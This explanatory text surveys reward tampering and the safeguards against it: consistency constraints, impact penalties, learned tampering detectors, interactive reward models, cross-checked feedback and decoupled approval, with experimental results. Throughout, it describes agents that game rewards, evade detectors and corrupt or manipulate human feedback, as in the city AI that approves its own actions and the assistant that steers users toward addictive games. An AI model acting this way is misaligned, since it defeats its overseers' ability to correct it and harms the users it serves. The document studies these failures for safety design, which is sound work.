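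Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, one model was produced by training the other further with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The further training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. The increase was largest in coding tasks, but it also appeared in most of the others, even though much of the training consisted of mathematics and programming with automatic graders. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that the graders had rewarded and how much from a general change in how the models reason. The first explanation would mean that a corruption missed in one environment can encourage others elsewhere.

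Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not test penalties in training, but they did test the simplest kind of list by telling the model, for each task, not to use the exploit they were measuring. This reduced exploitation almost to zero in the sales task. It made much less difference in the coding tasks, where the instruction forbade writing the expected answers into the code. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in real use, because developers would not know every exploit they needed to forbid.

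## Designs that do without a list of corruptions

The penalties in these experiments worked only on corruptions that a detector recognised, and the models often found others. A designer might therefore look for a safeguard that does not require a list of corruptions. She could forbid actions that disturb the agent's beliefs about its reward, punish every large change to the world, or train a network to recognise tampering from examples. She could also replace the preprogrammed setup with one in which people correct the reward while the agent runs.

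### Keeping beliefs about reward consistent

In 2016, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposed an agent that treats its reward as evidence about what its goal should be. In the paper's model, a judge looks at the state of the world, s, and gives it a reward u*(s). The agent does not know u*, the judge's *utility function*, which assigns a value to every state. The agent observes the reward through its sensors, so if it has rigged them to report 1, it observes 1 whatever the judge decided.

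The agent has two sets of beliefs. One, called B, is about what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in that state. The other, called C, is about the goal: C(u) is the probability that u is the judge's utility function. From C, the agent can calculate how likely it is that state s deserves a reward of r:

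C(r | s) = the sum of C(u) over every u for which u(s) = r

The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that could follow and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The agent may take an action only if the reward it expects to see matches its estimate of the correct reward for the state. Among the actions that pass this test, it picks the one with the highest expected value.

The paper's example is a chess program that can bring about either a neutral position or a lost one. The program assigns a probability of two-thirds to the judge wanting it to win, in which case the lost position is worth −1. It assigns the remaining one-third to the judge wanting it to lose, in which case the lost position is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 in both cases.

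Without the constraint, the program's best plan is to lose and rig its sensors to report a reward of 1. It would then see that reward for a lost position, conclude that the judge wanted it to lose, and value the position at 1. It would have arranged its evidence to favour a goal that is easier to achieve but less likely to be what the judge wants. The paper proves that an unconstrained agent values every action exactly as a standard reinforcement learning agent does.

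The constraint rules out this plan because the program would be certain to observe 1 with rigged sensors, but it assigns only a 1/3 probability that a lost position deserves 1. The constraint still allows the program to lose with working sensors, but the expected value of doing so is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position.

Theorem 14 generalises the example. For any action that passes the test, the expected value reduces to

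V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

summed over all states s and utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. This happens because, when B and C agree, the beliefs the agent expects to hold after seeing its reward are on average the ones it holds already. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge. What you see inside can tell you whether there is any milk, but your decision to look should not.

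The designer does not have to know which movements would subvert the sensors, or how the agent represents its sensors internally. She only has to be able to ask the agent for two probabilities. In place of a list, the design rests on three assumptions:

- B and C agree in every state in which the sensors work properly.
- At least one action passes the test.
- The sensors go wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with them.

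To satisfy the first assumption, the paper suggests putting the agent in a few situations where its sensors certainly work and solving for the values of C(u) that reproduce the agent's predictions. Two such situations were enough in a toy experiment with 20 states, seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions. A standard agent always chose a state in which its sensors reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent recovered C almost exactly, and under most settings it could take only actions that left the sensors alone.

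The designer still has to supply the candidate utility functions, and one bad candidate could undo the constraint. For example, a function might set the value of each state to whatever the sensors report. This function fits any reward the agent could observe, so no observation is evidence against it, and under it the agent could get as high a value as it wanted by rigging the sensors. The paper suggests that such functions might start with too little probability to matter. Alternatively, the designer could use only functions that barely respond to small parts of the state, assuming that the sensors are a small part.

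A practical agent's two sets of beliefs would also rarely match exactly, so the designer would have to tolerate some difference, ε. The chess program could then bias its sensors to raise the probability of seeing 1 after a loss from 1/3 to 1/3 + ε. Losing would be worth −1/3 + 2ε, and the program would prefer it once ε exceeded 1/6. The paper leaves open how sensitive its results are to such approximations.

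Some corruptions pass the test even when the match is exact. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 reports what a working sensor would, so jamming it there passes the test. The paper claims the same for the lost position, but its definition excludes this, because a working sensor would never report 0 for a loss. The program has no incentive to jam the sensor, but could do so by accident. The theorem also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The paper names longer sequences of actions as the natural next step, and an agent with a preprogrammed reward function would need that extension.

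### Punishing large changes

Many dramatic corruptions change a great deal besides the reward. The automated administrator that encrypted its whole system to protect one variable is an example. A designer might therefore hope to deter corruption by punishing the agent for any large effect on the world, with a score such as

score = reward − λ × (change compared with doing nothing),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. She no longer needs a list of corruptions, but she needs a way to measure change.

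In the fake-diamond world, much depends on that measure. Over 50 steps, honest work earned 49 and carrying four fake diamonds earned 152. Suppose the measure counts one unit of change for moving a real diamond and one for each fake. With a penalty of λ per unit, the honest plan scores 49 − λ and the corrupt plan 152 − 4λ. The honest plan beats the corrupt one if λ is above about 34 and beats doing nothing if λ is below 49, so a penalty between those values works.

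If the designer counts all four fakes as one change, since they affect a single lens, both plans lose λ, and the corrupt plan stays 103 ahead however large λ is. If she counts only objects that have moved, the fakes incur no penalty and only honest work is penalized. A penalty on change can deter a corruption only if, by the designer's measure, the corruption changes more than the task does.

A subtler measure would be based on what the agent could still achieve afterwards. An agent that moves a chair can move it back, so it would lose little, whereas breaking a vase would permanently reduce its options. The measure is sensible for such objects, but in the fake-diamond world it may rate the honest plan as more drastic than collecting fakes. An agent that collects fakes can clear its view at any time by trying to add a fifth, so collecting them removes almost none of its options. The honest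 agent can push a diamond but not pull it, so once it has pushed a diamond against a wall, it cannot get it away again.

Sensors are usually smaller and easier to alter than what they measure. Armstrong's weather-controlling AI could build small domes around the world's barometers or raise the pressure of the whole atmosphere, and the domes are by far the smaller change. A penalty for large effects would therefore push the AI towards building the domes.

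The reward function also has to calculate the size of the change from the agent's history. If the agent has covered its camera with a picture of an undisturbed room, the result may be zero. The penalty is therefore better suited to corruptions like the administrator's, which take a large and visible effort, than to covering a camera with a picture.

### Learning to recognise tampering

A designer who cannot describe tampering may still be able to collect examples of it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on such examples and used it as a penalty. They worked in REALab, the simulated world that stores each reward as the distance between two movable blocks.

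In their main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door that has a large apple worth 10 behind it. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value the agent read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the value the feedback program had written.

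The detector learned from labelled episodes, some from agents that tampered and some from agents that received the true reward directly and so had no reason to tamper. The penalty was proportional to the detector's estimate of the probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate exceeded 50%. Ending the episode was meant to stop the agent from continuing to tamper until it had overridden the penalty, which Theorem 19 does not rule out for a reward-signal agent.

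The detector appeared to work very well before anyone trained an agent against it. It caught every tampering episode of a standard agent whose behaviour it had not seen. When the researchers added it to the reward of an agent that received true rewards directly, that agent's accidental tampering fell from 6% of episodes to 2%. The detector never ended an episode early, so it was not punishing ordinary work.

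After training with the penalty, a standard agent still tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without the penalty. The rate for standard agents varied by about 20% between runs, so the penalty probably did not make things worse, but it clearly did not help. Earlier agents had moved one block to the desired position, whereas this one spun between the two blocks and nudged each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off.

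With the penalty, the agent took longer to learn to tamper, so a designer who stopped the experiment early might have thought the detector had solved the problem. Uesato and colleagues argue that a detector that missed nothing would be enough, but that the agent has an incentive to exploit any gap it can find. Six years later, Wong and colleagues saw language models adapt to their detectors in much the same way.

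Uesato and colleagues also describe a simpler use for a detector, which is to decide whether to release an agent. If the detector still finds tampering after training, the designers do not release the agent. This check is safer if the detector was not used in the reward, because training then has not rewarded the agent for evading it. If the detector did shape the reward, finding no tampering could mean either that the agent stopped tampering or that it learned to evade detection.

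The network still depends on examples of tampering, and the agent found a kind that the examples did not cover. A designer could instead train a detector only on honest episodes and have it flag any good reading reached in an unfamiliar way. Spinning between two blocks was unfamiliar, so this detector might have caught it. But an honest agent that discovers a faster way to collect apples also does something unfamiliar, and the designer would have to distinguish such discoveries from tampering or accept the false alarms. She would also have to be sure that all the training episodes were honest.

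### Why put a person back in the loop

A fixed reward function has no mechanism for detecting its own errors. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter considered how letting people respond to the agent while it runs might help deal with corrupted observations and badly specified rewards.

In the simplest version, a person hands out the rewards directly. There is then no reward program that could contain a mistake, and the agent gains nothing by fooling its own cameras, because the person looks at the results independently. But Everitt and Hutter found a counterpart to almost every problem this design removes. A robot with a reward button on its head could press it by banging its head against a wall. A more capable agent could give its supervisor a drug that makes people approve of everything, plant false memories of its good deeds, or edit the supervisor's news feed to make the world look better than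 it is.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, which had already happened, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it only looked, to the person judging it, as if it were holding the object. They concluded that rewards given directly by a person offer more problems than solutions. When a person gives the rewards directly, the agent has no reward function to inspect, which also makes a current-function agent much harder to build.

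They preferred an *interactive* setup, in which a program called a reward predictor learns from people's feedback and keeps learning after the agent starts. The agent can read the predictor's current version and use it to judge its plans. Later the same year, Leike and colleagues published a proposal that follows the same pattern, training a reward model with users' feedback.

An interactive reward can correct a corruption that nobody thought of before launch. If an agent builds a delusion box and feeds the predictor images of a finished task, a person who can see that the task is not finished can say so. The predictor then learns to give less reward for images like these, and the agent has to do some real work or invent another deception.

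Everitt and Hutter expect this to greatly reduce the incentive to corrupt observations but not to remove it. The size of the reduction depends on how quickly the predictor learns and how easily the agent finds new ways to fool it. Suppose a deception earns a reward of 1 per step until the feedback takes effect after 30 steps, and the agent then needs m steps without reward to find the next one. Its average reward is 30 / (30 + m) per step. If honest work earns 0.6 per step, deception earns more reward when the agent finds each new trick in fewer than 20 steps. A more capable agent would find tricks faster, and Everitt and Hutter add that an agent able to improve itself would probably not improve its reward predictor at the same rate.

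An AI that learns from feedback can corrupt that feedback. In one hypothetical scenario, a city puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and the AI learns what residents want from a website. The AI discovers that it can also submit preferences on the website. It begins to approve its own actions, including the act of approving them, until the residents' opinions hardly count.

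An agent can also mislead the predictor without tampering with the data. A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils might ask its supervisor a leading question to which almost anyone would answer "paper clips". The answer is genuine, but it reveals nothing about what the supervisor wants, and a simple predictor would not account for that.

A designer could avoid these problems by collecting all the feedback before the agent takes any action. Kumar and colleagues note that this may remove or severely limit opportunities for tampering. However, they expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the agent influence the next round of feedback. If the designer collects feedback only once, she is again using a preprogrammed reward function.

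### Checking one place from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower never gets a reliable reading of the shower's true reward. Everitt and colleagues (2017) propose *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can also receive information about the rewards of other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

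Suppose a robot can visit two rooms, at most one of which corrupts what it hears there. In both rooms, it hears that the first room is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. This report must be true, because a false one would require both rooms to be corrupt. A robot with ordinary rewards would see only a 0 in the first room and a 1 in the second. Those could be the true values, but either room might be corrupt, so both rooms could also be worth 0 or both could be worth 1.

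Two rooms are enough here only because their reports agree. If they disagreed, the robot could not tell which was correct. Theorem 19 therefore requires more reports. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With two corrupt states, for example, five reports are enough, since at least three are correct and the agent can take a majority vote.

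The theorem guarantees only that this learning takes a finite time on average. On a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where no square is more than eight moves from any other, the bound in the proof is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. The bound assumes that the agent moves at random, and a more systematic search would be far faster. Theorem 20 shows that an agent that maximises expected true reward will eventually do as well, on average, as one that knew the environment from the start. Without decoupled feedback, the same agent could miss almost all the true reward available.

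Whether a real system meets the condition depends on where its information comes from. Everitt and colleagues compare four sources:

| Source of information | What the agent can check | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only the state it is in | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | States it could soon reach from there | Often not |
| Stories about what people value | Any state that a story can describe | Plausibly |
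| Occasional careful evaluation by a supervisor | Any state, from the safety of a laboratory | Plausibly |

Researchers disagreed about whether *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is vulnerable to corruption. In this design, the agent watches a person who knows the true reward function and infers it from what the person does. Some argued that such an agent is immune because it uses what it sees only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt that evidence. Others thought it was just as vulnerable as an agent with ordinary rewards.

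Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the agent is misled without any such interest. There are two rooms, and whenever the agent watches the person from the second room, the person seems to choose to be there. Either the person prefers that room or the agent misperceives people in it, and no observation from the first room can help the agent tell which is true. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it stays in the second room permanently, although the person may have wanted the first. The example is much more contrived than a faulty shower, so these agents may be less vulnerable in practice.

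Cross-checking replaces the list of corruptions with a limit on how many states can be corrupt. The limit makes sense when the fault lies in a place, such as the shower. Reports from more places will not expose a picture taped to the agent's lens, because it travels with the agent, or a bias that every source shares. Everitt and colleagues suggest that combining several kinds of evidence is probably safest, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents.

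A trustworthy check may exist but cost too much to use often. In an example by Kumar and colleagues, an AI runs a trading firm with many assets that are hard to value, and it finds small changes to the accounting program that overstate the profit. The firm could check the accounts by selling everything it owns, which might reveal that assets recorded at a million dollars sell for only ten dollars. But selling everything regularly would lose the firm a lot of money even when the accounts were correct.

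### Rating an action the agent does not take

Uesato and colleagues found a way to separate feedback from corruption without sending the agent back to a laboratory. Their method, *decoupled approval*, uses a supervisor who rates single actions by how good they are overall, including their later consequences. At each step:

1. The agent draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other.
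2. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, which is the *query*.
3. It reads the supervisor's rating of the query. The action it carried out may have corrupted this rating.
4. The training algorithm makes the query more likely or less likely in future, depending on the rating.

Suppose an assistant can either work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the assistant receives at that step. If the supervisor rates the action the assistant takes, the assistant receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

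Now suppose the assistant uses decoupled approval and currently presses the button half the time. On average, the button adds 5 to every rating, whichever action the query is about. Queries about working therefore average 6, and queries about the button average 5. Working is still rated 1 higher, as it would be without the button, so training makes it more common.

The general result, Proposition 7, covers corruptions that add the same amount to every rating the agent could have received in a given situation. These corruptions don't change the average training update. They push up the probability of every action equally, and the pushes cancel out because the probabilities must add up to 1. The proof is for policy-gradient training. A version based on Q-learning needs an additional correction, because the algorithm would otherwise update some actions more often than others. Uesato and colleagues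 found a case in which, without the correction, the agent learned to tamper.

The supervisor does not have to recognise the corruption. In the example, the supervisor rates the button at 0 because it does no work, not because it alters ratings. Decoupled approval therefore removes the need for a list of corruptions, but only against corruptions that affect all queries in the same way.

The researchers tested the method on the same apple-gathering task that had defeated their detector. The table gives averages over two training runs.

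| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Receives true rewards directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

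The better of the two decoupled agents tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering, which did so by accident in 6% of episodes. However, agents that received ratings for their own actions, without decoupling, had already achieved most of the improvement over the standard agent, tampering in only 18% or 26% of episodes. They try to get the best rating for each action separately, so they tamper with blocks they pass but have no reason to cross the room for one. This myopia might be enough in a task that keeps the agent away from its feedback mechanism.

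Decoupling removed much of what remained. Results for these agents differed by less than 3% between runs, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Decoupling made little difference to the policy-gradient agent's true reward.

The ratings in these tests came from a neural network, not a person. The researchers had first trained this network on the same task with direct access to the true rewards, so the supervisor already contained a solution to the task, much like the reward function in Claim 7 that gives reward only for an approved policy. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a good supervisor through a channel it can corrupt, but not where a designer would get such a supervisor. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took and foresee their long-term effects. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, which is far more feedback than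 people could provide.

### When the corruption favours one answer

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action can raise its own ratings more than those of other actions. They call such an action *self-aggrandising*. In the button example, suppose pressing the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing. If the assistant presses it with probability p, queries about the button receive 10p on average and queries about working receive 1. Training still favours working when p is below 0.1, but above that it favours the button, and each update makes pressing more likely and so raises its ratings further.

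An agent that starts with good habits might therefore stay safe even when the assumption fails. Uesato and colleagues suspect something similar, because their agents did well in REALab, where the assumption does not hold exactly either, but they leave a proof to later work. However, an agent that already presses the button often, perhaps because it learned to elsewhere, would not recover.

Influence over people is probably of this kind. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and steers the user towards addictive games, because a user who wants games is easier to satisfy. The user comes to rate games more highly and other suggestions no higher than before. Decoupled approval does not cancel this effect, as it would if the user were simply in a better mood and all ratings rose together. The same happens when an assistant persuades people that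 the services it can easily automate matter most, or that its critics should not be trusted.

In their formal model, Kumar and colleagues define the user's true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. A designer has no record of those preferences, and people also change their minds for good reasons, sometimes because an assistant has told them something useful. She has to decide which influences on the user are legitimate before she can call a change in the ratings a corruption, just as she had to decide which changes to a camera were legitimate.
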